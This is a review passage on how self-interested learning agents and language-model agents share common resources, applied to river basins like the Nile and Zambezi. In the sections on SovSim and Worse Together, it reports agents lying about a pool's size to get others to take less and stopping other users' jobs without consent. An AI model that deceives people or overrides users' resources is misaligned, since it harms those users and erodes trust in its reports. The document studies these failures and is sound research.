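The harm an agent does by ignoring its neighbours depends on its location. Giuliani's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Agent–based water resources management in complex decision–making contexts*, models a hypothetical river with six users and increases the weight each user gives to its own benefit, one user at a time. In a dry year, one user gained about 1.5 and the others lost almost 8, a spillover coefficient of about 5. Another gained almost 10 and the others lost about 5, a coefficient of about 0.5. A basin authority that could restrain only one of them should start with the first, even though the second gains more.

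### What it is worth to know the upstream plans

Long before these systems existed, Giuliani and Castelletti (2013), in *Assessing the value of cooperation and information exchange*, distinguished between a downstream country's wish to know what upstream dams will do and its wish to have them operated differently. They modelled the Zambezi, which eight countries share, using its four largest reservoirs and three groups of decision makers. Zambia runs two dams on a tributary for electricity. Zambia and Zimbabwe run Kariba, on the main river, also for electricity. Mozambique, furthest downstream, runs Cahora Bassa to generate electricity and to supply enough water to the river's delta, but the upstream groups consider neither of these objectives in their decisions.

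These agents don't learn from trial and error. Each month they forecast the inflow, plan the next three months and carry out the first step of the plan. The study compares three arrangements:

- *No cooperation:* each group plans for itself, and Mozambique treats whatever arrives from upstream as chance.
- *Coordination:* each group still plans for itself, but the upstream groups share their river data and their objectives. Mozambique can then work out in advance what they will release.
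- *Full cooperation:* all the dams follow one plan with shared objectives.

The upstream groups make the same decisions in the first two arrangements, so any gain from the second comes from the shared information alone. Giuliani and Castelletti found that sharing information helped the downstream agents adapt and especially benefited the environment. This is plausible because the delta needs a surge of water in February and March, and an operator who knows what water is coming can save some for it.

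Information can't remove the conflict, and the thesis shows how large it is even if everybody cooperates. If operators run all the dams for electricity, the dams generate 34 terawatt-hours a year, and the delta falls short of its target flow by an average of 3,143 cubic metres per second in those two months. If operators run them all for the delta, the shortfall drops to 703, but the dams generate only 29 terawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, each cubic metre per second restored to the delta costs about $163,000 a year in lost electricity. Giuliani thinks the generation figures are probably too high, so the comparison between the two plans is more reliable than either total.

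In this model the upstream countries lose nothing by sharing information and have no reason to lie, since nothing Mozambique does with the information affects their turbines. Yet Giuliani notes that upstream countries tend to restrict information to keep a favourable position. They may be thinking of the next negotiation, in which a neighbour with good data could show exactly how much their dams harm it.

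Later work on the Nile suggests that sharing information is more valuable than one might expect. *Operational planning of WEF infrastructure* (Verhagen, van der Zaag and Abraham, 2021) simulated water, electricity and farming in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt from 1990 to 2009. Compared with separate planning, sharing river-flow information raised the region's economic returns by 9 percent. The gain rose to 10 percent when the countries also shared trade information, and to 15 percent with full coordination. Flow information alone therefore provided three-fifths of the benefit of full coordination, largely because it let farmers, especially in Sudan, use their water more effectively. However, the simulation ends before Ethiopia's large dam existed. The dam gives Ethiopia much more control over the flow, so both knowing its plans and changing them are probably worth more now.

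*Water food energy nexus for transboundary cooperation in Eastern Africa* (Elsayed, Djordjevic and Savic, 2022) estimates that operating the Ethiopian dam cooperatively would raise hydropower in the whole basin by about 547 gigawatt-hours a year, or 1 percent, while the dam itself would generate about 2,000 less, or 19 percent. If both figures describe the same change, the other power plants would gain about 2,550. Running the dam for Ethiopia alone would then mean that the others lose 1.27 units of electricity for each unit Ethiopia gains, before counting any effect on farms. A coordinator that maximized the basin's electricity would therefore tell Ethiopia to give up almost a fifth of the dam's output to raise the basin's total by 1 percent. Ethiopia would have good reason to switch the coordinator off unless the others paid for the loss.

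## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents on shared resources

The teams that designed the dam programs for the Nile and California wanted the whole system to do well. Governments that distrust each other would more likely each train a program to serve their own region. Fu and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had used multi-agent learning only on small water systems, so most of the evidence on how self-interested learners share a resource comes from simulated games.

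### The apple field

Much of this work builds on a game that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they pick. A picked apple is more likely to grow back when more apples remain within two squares. The chance per step is 10 percent with five or more nearby and 1 percent with one or two. With none, it can't grow back until the game resets after 1,000 steps, so an agent that picks the last apple in a patch gains 1 but leaves nothing there for any agent until the reset.

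Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the field for 25 steps. Firing earns no reward and carries no penalty except the time it takes. Each agent sees part of the field and learns separately, using a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

The researchers measured efficiency as the total reward per step, and sustainability as the average time at which agents pick their apples. Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives a sustainability of about 500, while steady picking that strips the field in the first 200 steps gives about 100. Equality is

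E = 1 − Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × ΣRᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents, and the sum of differences counts each pair twice. Equal totals give a score of 1. If one of four agents takes everything, the score is 0.25. The score does not depend on the size of the harvest, so agents that are equally poor also score 1.

For about the first 900 games, the agents picked whatever apples they came across, and the field stayed healthy. Then they became good at finding apples. At the worst point, they stripped the field about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Becoming more skilful had left every agent worse off, as in the two-region model when both optimizers improve.

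The harvest began to recover around game 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other, at first only when apples were scarce and later when there were plenty. With several agents out of play at any moment, the rest could pick freely without stripping the field. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026) still attributes the game's sustainability to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint.

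In another test, only one agent had the beam. It settled in a small territory, drove the others out and harvested there sustainably. The eleven unarmed agents depleted most of the remaining field and earned less. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled rooms, rewards were least equal where a room had a single entrance and was easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard a room usually lost its advantage later, but kept it on a map where one room grew apples faster.

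The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, whatever the others did. Yet the total harvest was highest when seven agents didn't use it.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

An obvious remedy is to change what the agents want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. At each step, agent i learns from the reward

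uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N−1)) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N−1)) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The agent's own reward is rᵢ, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones count less. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, a simple form of envy, and the β term penalises it for being ahead, a simple form of guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

If two agents have just earned rewards of 10 and 4, and earlier rewards are ignored, a guilt term would lower the richer agent's reward to 9.7, while an envy term would lower the poorer agent's to −26. With the envy term, the poorer agent's reward would rise to −1 if its rival lost 5 apples, even if nobody else got them.

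Hughes and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents. In Harvest, their version of the apple field, the beam takes 50 units of reward from its target and 1 from the shooter. Guilt helped only a little. Envious agents fined those that picked too much, and one of them in a group was enough to make the harvest sustainable. However, the fines used up a huge share of the group's gains.

In a second game, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing directly. Guilt worked well here, and in groups where all five agents had it, two regularly cleaned while the others picked apples. Envy didn't help, because fining an idle agent doesn't clean the water. Guilt works only if most of the group has it, since agents without it can benefit from the others' cleaning without doing any.

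Taking a neighbour's water is like overpicking in Harvest, while cloud seeding that also brings rain to the neighbour is more like cleaning the river in Cleanup. Regions that don't know whether their spillover coefficient is positive or negative can't tell which of the two remedies their programs need.

Later studies have made the early success look less general. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents with this kind of inequity aversion still left hardly any apples on the field, and a preference that combined altruism with fairness did better. The games remain standard tests. *SocialJax* (2025) includes an open apple field, one divided into rooms, and one in which particular players have to defend a room. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), current frontier models don't fully resolve either the harvesting or the cleaning dilemma.

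The formula also requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which rival governments would be unlikely to reveal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) presents a method that removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it sees happening to them. In the cleaning game, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In the harvesting game, agents that saw the true rewards harvested more in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

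This method works best when everyone values the same things. If they don't, each agent in effect measures the other's gains and losses by its own values. In the earlier example, a unit of water is worth 5 to a city and 2 to farmers. A program trained for the farmers would value the city's losses at 2 a unit, so it would treat diverting water from the city as an even exchange, although the city loses two and a half times what the farmers gain.

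### Four valves on one water supply

Pretorius and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to water. Each of their four valves delivered 0.025 units per step when open. They first trained controllers at seven refill rates from 0.03 to 0.1 units per step, the highest of which was enough to keep every valve open. Controllers trained with plenty of water learned to leave their valves open, and those trained with less usually learned to close them some of the time. They labelled a controller cooperative if its valve was closed more than 35 percent of the time and defecting if it was closed less than 25 percent. They then mixed the two types in groups of four, with a refill rate of 0.055 and runs of 100 steps, to see which type received more water.

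If all four valves stay open, the plant is empty after 11 steps, the run ends, and each sector has received about 0.28 units. If each valve is closed 40 percent of the time, the water lasts for all 100 steps and each sector receives 1.5 units. If one controller never closes its valve while the other three keep to 40 percent, the plant runs dry after 33 steps and that controller has received 0.83 units, less than if it had also kept to 40 percent.

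The study compared seven learning methods. In one, the controllers share nothing. In three, they receive information such as their neighbours' observations, actions or policies. In the other three (DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm), they also send messages and learn what to put in them. In the main test, each controller's objective included its neighbours' rewards, weighted by α = 0.1.

The controllers that shared no information had two equilibria. In one, all four cooperated and the total was the highest possible. In the other, two cooperated and two did not, and none could gain by switching alone, so the plant could get stuck with a lower total. DIAL and CommNet had equilibria with the highest total, but the cooperating and defecting controllers received unequal amounts. NeurComm was the only method with which a controller always did best by cooperating, no matter how many others cooperated.

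NeurComm's success depended on the weight given to neighbours. When each controller cared only about its own sector (α = 0), full cooperation with DIAL and CommNet, but not with NeurComm, was an equilibrium that was best for both the individual and the group. This reversal has no obvious explanation and may be partly due to chance. Pretorius and colleagues warn that some of their payoff estimates rest on very few distinct samples, in a few cases effectively one, so it would be unwise to use this ranking to choose a method for a real waterworks.

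The finding about scarcity may matter more. When the refill dropped from 0.042 to 0.03, controllers using three of the four methods that did not use messages closed their valves less often, even though the plant then needed more restraint. An operator who tested such a system only in normal years might not discover this until a drought.

### Programs that learn to divide a common pool

A designer can train a program to decide how much each user gets, instead of changing what the users want. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager allocates units from the pool, and each player decides how much to return and how much to keep as earnings. Returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200. If everyone returns 71 percent,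 the pool refills and the group keeps 57 units a round.

The temptation to keep more is strong. Under equal shares, each player gets 50 units from a full pool. Returning 71 percent of that costs a player about 36 units now and adds only 12.5 to the same player's next share, because the other three also benefit. The researchers wrote a simple rule that can be set anywhere between equal and proportional shares:

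player i's share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/Σc

R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the last round, and Σc is the total that all four players returned. Shares are equal at w = 1 and proportional to past returns at w = 0.

To train a learned manager, the team recorded people playing under many values of w and built neural networks that imitated them. The team then trained the manager on these virtual players to maximise their total earnings. New human players then played 40-round games under the managers, with 40 groups for each type of manager.

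Equal shares usually led to collapse, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 percent of games. With proportional shares, 60 percent of games lasted, but never with all four players active, because anyone who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. Earnings were about 150 percent greater under the learned manager than under proportional shares. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2 under the learned manager and just under 0.4 under proportional shares.

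The learned manager gave nearly equal shares when the pool was large and favoured reliable contributors when it was small. It typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. Koster and colleagues turned the main idea into a rule simple enough to explain, in which the weight on equal shares is w = (R/200)²² and R is the number of units in the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full at 200 units, 0.32 at 190, 0.10 at 180 and almost zero at 150.

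In a second experiment, the simple rule earned players about as much as the learned manager and divided the earnings more equally. A retrained manager later produced higher earnings than the simple rule but did not divide them more equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the learned manager's goal.

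*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to networks, using 50 simulated individuals instead of human players. Each has a pool that they share with their neighbours, so those with more connections draw on more pools. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and anyone who becomes too poor can no longer contribute. Equal division drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional division kept about half of the individuals cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, a learned planner brought cooperation close to 100 percent over 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

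The planner needed hand-written rules to imitate during training. Without them, all eight runs failed, and average cooperation was 5 percent. With the full set, including one based on Koster and colleagues' simple rule, seven of eight runs succeeded. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the planner's results worsened on two of the four network types, but a simpler rule that Oin and colleagues extracted from it kept working on all four. This rule divides each pool according to how rich the pool's members are and how many connections its owner has. In both studies, the learned program was thus most useful as a source of ideas for a rule that people could inspect. Such a rule could also be included in a treaty far more easily than a neural network.

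People or programs subject to a learned rule may also adapt to it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Economist, an earlier project in which a learned planner set taxes for simulated workers, who learned ways to game the taxes. The paper's system sets rewards rather than taxes. It compares whole games by a chosen group measure, such as sustainability or equality, and learns to reward the actions that lead to better games. In the apple game, it came closer to the chosen measure than ordinary rewards did. Regions that adopted such a system would still have to agree on the measure.

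### Unequal agents

Almost all of these games treat every agent alike, but neighbouring regions differ in size, climate and position. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Harvest with unequal agents, in which five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Agents without social rewards shot each other and still overused the field, so the recovery seen in 2017 isn't guaranteed.

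The envy and guilt formula made matters worse because it penalised low earners for falling behind, which they did however they behaved. The penalty was so heavy that they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Under a related formula, which rewards agents for keeping a set balance between their own results and the others', the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners because this narrowed the gap. A dry region will usually have less water than a wet one even if both are managed perfectly, so a program running the dry region under either formula might give up or look for ways to harm its neighbour.

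Demir and colleagues also used a game with no shared stock to deplete, in which two agents collect red and blue coins and each owns one colour. Picking up any coin earns 1, but if it belongs to the other agent, the owner loses 2. Counting only this penalty, s is 2. In the unequal version, when the low earner takes the other's coin, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 3, so s is 6. When the high earner does so, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so s is about 0.67. Agents that maximised only their own rewards took every coin they could and averaged zero.

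The proposed correction compares each agent with its own record:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Together with two other changes, this correction led both agents to collect only their own coins, and it also improved results in Harvest. Applied to regions, though, the formula can treat the one with less water as better off. Suppose a district below an old dam has never received more than 4 units of water or less than 2, while its upstream neighbour has received between 10 and 20. In a year when the district gets 4 and the neighbour gets 15, the district scores 1 and the neighbour 0.5, because the dam has kept the district's past supply low.

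### When one region is upstream

In the apple field and the water plant, an agent that takes too much eventually suffers from the shortage it causes, but an upstream region may not. Suppose the 6 units that the plant can supply in 100 steps flow past the four controllers along a river instead. If the controller furthest upstream never closes its valve, it receives 2.5 units, which is 1 more than an equal share, and the other three share the remaining 3.5. In the plant, the same behaviour left the greedy controller with 0.83 units. On the river, more training would only reinforce keeping the valve open.

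Exclusion also works differently on a river. The armed agent in the apple field looked after its territory because it would collect the future harvest. Ethiopia has the same reason to manage its reservoir carefully, but that doesn't help Egypt, which objects to water being kept behind the dam. A neighbour's loss can therefore continue for as long as private control preserves the stock.

Losses also show up immediately in the games. Hughes and colleagues found that penalties for envy and guilt stopped helping when delayed, because the agents could no longer connect a penalty with the action that had caused it. A river gauge could supply such a signal within hours. For cloud seeding, researchers might need decades to estimate the neighbour's loss, and until then a program couldn't learn from a penalty based on it.

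Learned managers depend on being able to withhold the shared resource from any player, and river basins rarely have anyone who can do that. Koster and colleagues' manager controlled the whole pool and could give an uncooperative player nothing for a few rounds, but nobody can withhold the Blue Nile from Ethiopia, where the river begins. A manager could withhold money or electricity instead if the downstream countries paid into a common fund, but the experiments didn't test this.

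None of these experiments trains self-interested learners arranged in a fixed order along a river. A first version would take little work, because Pretorius and colleagues published their code and it would only need to put the four valves in a line, so that each controller gets the water that those upstream leave.

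## Experiments with language-model agents on shared resources

Governments could also give decisions about water to agents built on *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An operator instructs such an agent in plain words, and the agent can explain itself and talk to other agents. Unlike the agents in the apple field, it doesn't need thousands of practice games. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well these agents share resources.

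### Five agents and a lake

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out instead. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. This would give each agent 120 tons over a 12-month game, compared with 20 if they emptied the lake in the first month.

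Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight never sustained any resource for 12 months and typically exhausted it within two. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. The models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, perhaps because the fishery has only one quantity to track.

Many of the failures look more like poor planning than greed. Models that had to choose a harvest alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as prompting the agents to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also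 gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

Talking also limited overuse, which rose by 22 percent among the four best models when they had no monthly discussion. But the agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent and the average haul from 66 units to 35.

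### What newer models do in the fishery

Newer models do better, but not reliably. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units a round, and one that runs out of savings drops out for good. A full lake yields 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, yet in 19 of 40 runs at least one agent dropped out or the lake collapsed. When the agents could write binding rules and vote on them, this happened in 10 of 40 runs. The improvement may be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

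The results were much worse when the lake shrank. In one version it shrank to 65 units, and the agents could all survive only by saving some of the early surplus. They managed this in 2 of 40 runs, with or without rules. In another version it shrank to 56 units, too few to feed all five agents from the catch alone, and even with rules only one run in 40 ended without starvation. This is a bad sign for water management, because much of a dam operator's job is storing surplus water before a drought.

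Two changes each raised that figure to 11 of 40. With more time to reason, the agents voted members out of the group in all 11 successful runs. With a common reserve of 100 units at the start, all five agents remained at the end of ten of the 11 successful runs. Regions can't remove a neighbour that shares their river, so the reserve seems the more useful result for them.

Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. In a controlled test of one such law, they voted for it 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. If governments react similarly, they will agree on drought cuts more easily before they know who will bear them.

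### When one agent has more power

The agents in GovSim all have the same powers, unlike regions along a river. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes SovSim, which varies these powers. Four agents draw on a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size. Each may take up to $30 a round, but the pool recovers fully only if they take no more than $60 in total. In one game, all four act at once. In the rest, one agent acts last, after seeing what the other three took. This agent is either a "boss", with the same $30 limit, or a "king", who may take everything that is left. In the final game, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

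The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each model played each game five times.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 11 models in the study, the survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower with a king and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie.

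Restraint is easier in SovSim than in GovSim, so the good results among equals don't mean that these models have solved GovSim. In each SovSim round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. An agent that takes 3 more units earns 1 more from its take but loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, a net gain of only 0.25. The other three agents together lose 2.25. In GovSim, an agent earns nothing from fish left in the lake until it catches them later.

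The kings' behaviour was often bad for the kings as well. With GPT-4o-mini, the four agents' total payoff fell from 1,032 among equals to 42 under a king, so even a king who received all 42 would have had far less than an equal share of 1,032. The same model chose sustainable amounts every time in a separate test, so the problem wasn't an inability to calculate them. The word "king" doesn't seem to explain the result either. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for two models, GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs, while GPT-4o survived in all five.

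Human kings took less than some of these models. In a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, on which SovSim is based, 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. In the first round of SovSim, GPT-4o took $17.40, Llama-3.3-70B took $60 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The people played only once, so they had less reason to hold back than a model with 11 rounds left.

Agents playing a king who could lie about the size of the shared pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating the size so that the others would take less. An upstream operator who under-reports a river's flow gains in the same way. In other respects the king is a poor model of an upstream country, because a king who takes too much soon runs short as well.

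### Nine households along a river

In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) used language models in a simulation of 100 years of farming on the Amu Darya in Central Asia. The agents are nine households placed in order along the river, an arrangement that none of the reinforcement-learning games has. Each household decides every year how many fields to irrigate. The river ends in a lake with fish, where the households furthest downstream have first access.

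Three language models (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B) made the farmers' decisions. Each model was prompted to be selfish, balanced or altruistic, and based its decisions on either a description of the farm's situation or a simple game between neighbours that a language model had derived. The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and input.

Prompting agents to be altruistic usually helped. When DeepSeek-R1 agents worked from the description, final budgets ranged from −7,133 to 2,850 with selfish agents and from −1,204 to 1,638 with altruistic ones. But when gpt-oss-20b played the game between neighbours, the poorest household ended 3,122 in debt under the altruistic prompt and only 895 in debt under the selfish one.

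Upstream withdrawals caused only part of the debts. In the version with the game, households kept paying to irrigate fields even as their budgets shrank, and the models never chose to leave all the fields unirrigated. A downstream agent that can't recognize when to stop planting loses more money to its neighbour's withdrawals than it has to.

Shi and colleagues also tried a version in which a person refined the game and a conventional solver found its equilibrium. This let them add a tax on withdrawals. Between two neighbours who choose s₁ and s₂ fields, the upstream household pays

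τ × (s₁ + s₂) × s₁

With τ = 0.25, an upstream household with 6 fields pays 15 in tax, and its downstream neighbour with 4 fields pays 10 under the same formula. Final budgets ranged from −246 to 3,310 without the tax and from 4,042 to 4,620 with it, so the poorest household with the tax ended richer than the richest without it. This is probably because enough water reached the lake to keep the fishery alive, and all the households both farmed and fished.

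The reported budgets appear to count income from farming and fishing but not the tax payments, which may make the result look better than it is. The solver responds to a tax exactly as the formula implies, but a language model might not, and Shi and colleagues didn't test one with the tax.

### Whose arguments prevail

Agents that represent people may also have to argue about a project before anyone builds it. *Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate over a proposed reservoir of 80 million cubic metres in Chile's Longaví basin. The agents were based on interviews, press articles and a survey of 293 water users, and included 75 smallholders, 25 larger producers, three canal presidents, a forestry company and the state hydraulic agency. Each month some of them exchanged arguments written by a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and an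 evaluator judged whether the listener's position had changed.

In four scenarios, the researchers varied how often agents talked and whether an environmental group and the river's water-user organization took part. Support started at about 41 percent and fell to zero in all four, after 10 to 14 months without the two organizations and 7 or 8 months with them. In the scenarios without them, 77 to 79 percent of changes of opinion came from one smallholder persuading another. The state agency persuaded nobody in three scenarios and succeeded in 10 percent of its exchanges in the fourth.

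Much of this follows from how the researchers built the model. Smallholders make up about 70 percent of the agents, so random pairing alone would put two smallholders together in about half of the conversations. The researchers also defined the state agency as a collector of other agents' arguments "without persuasive capacity", so its failure to persuade is weak evidence about real agencies. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues acknowledge that the unanimous opposition may reflect a bias in the language model towards criticism of large projects.

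That possible bias is probably the most important lesson for regions. If two governments let agents built on the same model debate a dam, the model's bias could influence the outcome more than either side's arguments, and nobody would see this from a single debate. Repeating the debate with a different model would be an easy way to check.

### One agent for each user

Most of these studies compare agents with one another or with an ideal result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator that serves all users with teams in which each user has their own agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four environments: a budget for AI computing, a queue of software changes before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. The experiments used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

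In the computing environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and the budget is 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 percent, teams that could exchange messages scored 30 percent, and teams that couldn't scored 7 percent. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32, 12 and 2 percent.

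In larger teams, many agents did nothing, and this was a bigger problem than overuse in the GovSim sense. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished, and no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An authority that judged regional agents only by their total benefit might therefore prefer the ones that override their neighbours.

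The remedies that worked differed between environments. The table gives results for Opus 5.

| Environment | Team | Coordinator | Team with remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 97% | A shared priority order, and a lead that drops the last change |
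| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% | Firmer instructions about booking urgent patients |

In the group orders, one user has a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they only reran them. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than rerunning. Dam operators could similarly prevent a program from changing a release until it has read its neighbours' latest notices.

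### Correct news that sends everyone the same way

Even well-informed agents that all act can waste a resource by making the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the official report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents have one round left. If m of them choose A and b choose B, the number of finished jobs is

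min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The best result is eight finished jobs, for example with seven agents at A and two at B. When all nine agents learned that a job had just succeeded at A, those using four of the five models sent nearly every job there. About six jobs finished, and B stood idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

The crowding didn't even serve each agent's own interest. If the other eight go to A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of finishing there but is certain to finish at B. All nine read identical text and none could see the others' choices, so nothing singled out one agent to go to B. Telling two of the models how many competitors remained didn't remove the crowding.

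Some models finished more jobs when each agent in a group received a different random number. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with identical ones, while Gemini finished 7.25 and 5.50. Sol's total requests to A barely changed (158 of 216 with different numbers and 160 with identical ones), so its gain came almost entirely from spreading the choices within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to A, and GPT-6 Luna changed very little. Haiku did spread its jobs under an explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A.

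Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found the same weakness in agents that must divide up a set of targets without talking. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't specify which target belonged to whom. Asking each agent to predict the other helped only partly, since an agent that predicts a copy of itself tends to repeat its own reasoning. In their remedy, each agent first divides up the whole task and then takes the part that matches its role. In GovSim, the total harvest was 400 with this method, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another.

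Regional agents that read the same forecast could crowd in the same way, though this is an inference, since neither study tested dams or cloud seeding. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts a storm in four days, and the agents at three dams on separate tributaries each decide to make room by releasing 400 cubic metres per second tomorrow. Each plan is sensible on its own, but if the channel through a town below all three dams can carry only 900, the combined 1,200 floods the town before any rain falls. Releases on three different days would have done no harm.

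In the server experiment, crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when there was time for another round. Simultaneous dam releases are likewise harmless if the channel can carry them all. Real dams differ in size and in how full they are, so their agents would have less similar information than the nine in the experiment. The danger would grow if many regions bought the same model and forecast. Assigning each dam a release day in advance would probably be safer than relying on random numbers, which some models ignored.

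### Which failures could affect water

The studies describe four failures, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of task. No study used a real river or fishery, so "physical" here means a simulation of one.

| Failure | Simulated physical resources | Computing and office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking too much | Fish, pasture, clean water and irrigation | Not the main problem |
| Failing to act | Only as votes against rules the group needed | Large teams with a computing budget |
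| Acting alike | Indirect evidence from GovSim | Servers |
| Overriding others | Not tested | Computing jobs and group orders |

Some of these gaps come from the design of the games. In GovSim every agent must choose a catch each month, so none can stall, and none can directly interfere with another's catch. Real operators can do nothing for a week while a reservoir fills. A regional agent with access to a shared control system might also be able to close a neighbour's gates, which an agent that controls only its own dam can't do.

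The failures also call for different remedies. A tax or a limit addresses overuse but won't make an idle agent open a gate before a flood. Making every agent more attentive to the forecast could reduce idleness but worsen crowding. An operator who sees only that the river ran too low or too high can't tell which failure caused it, so it would be worth recording what each agent reads and does from the start.

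## Objectives and limits that take neighbours into account

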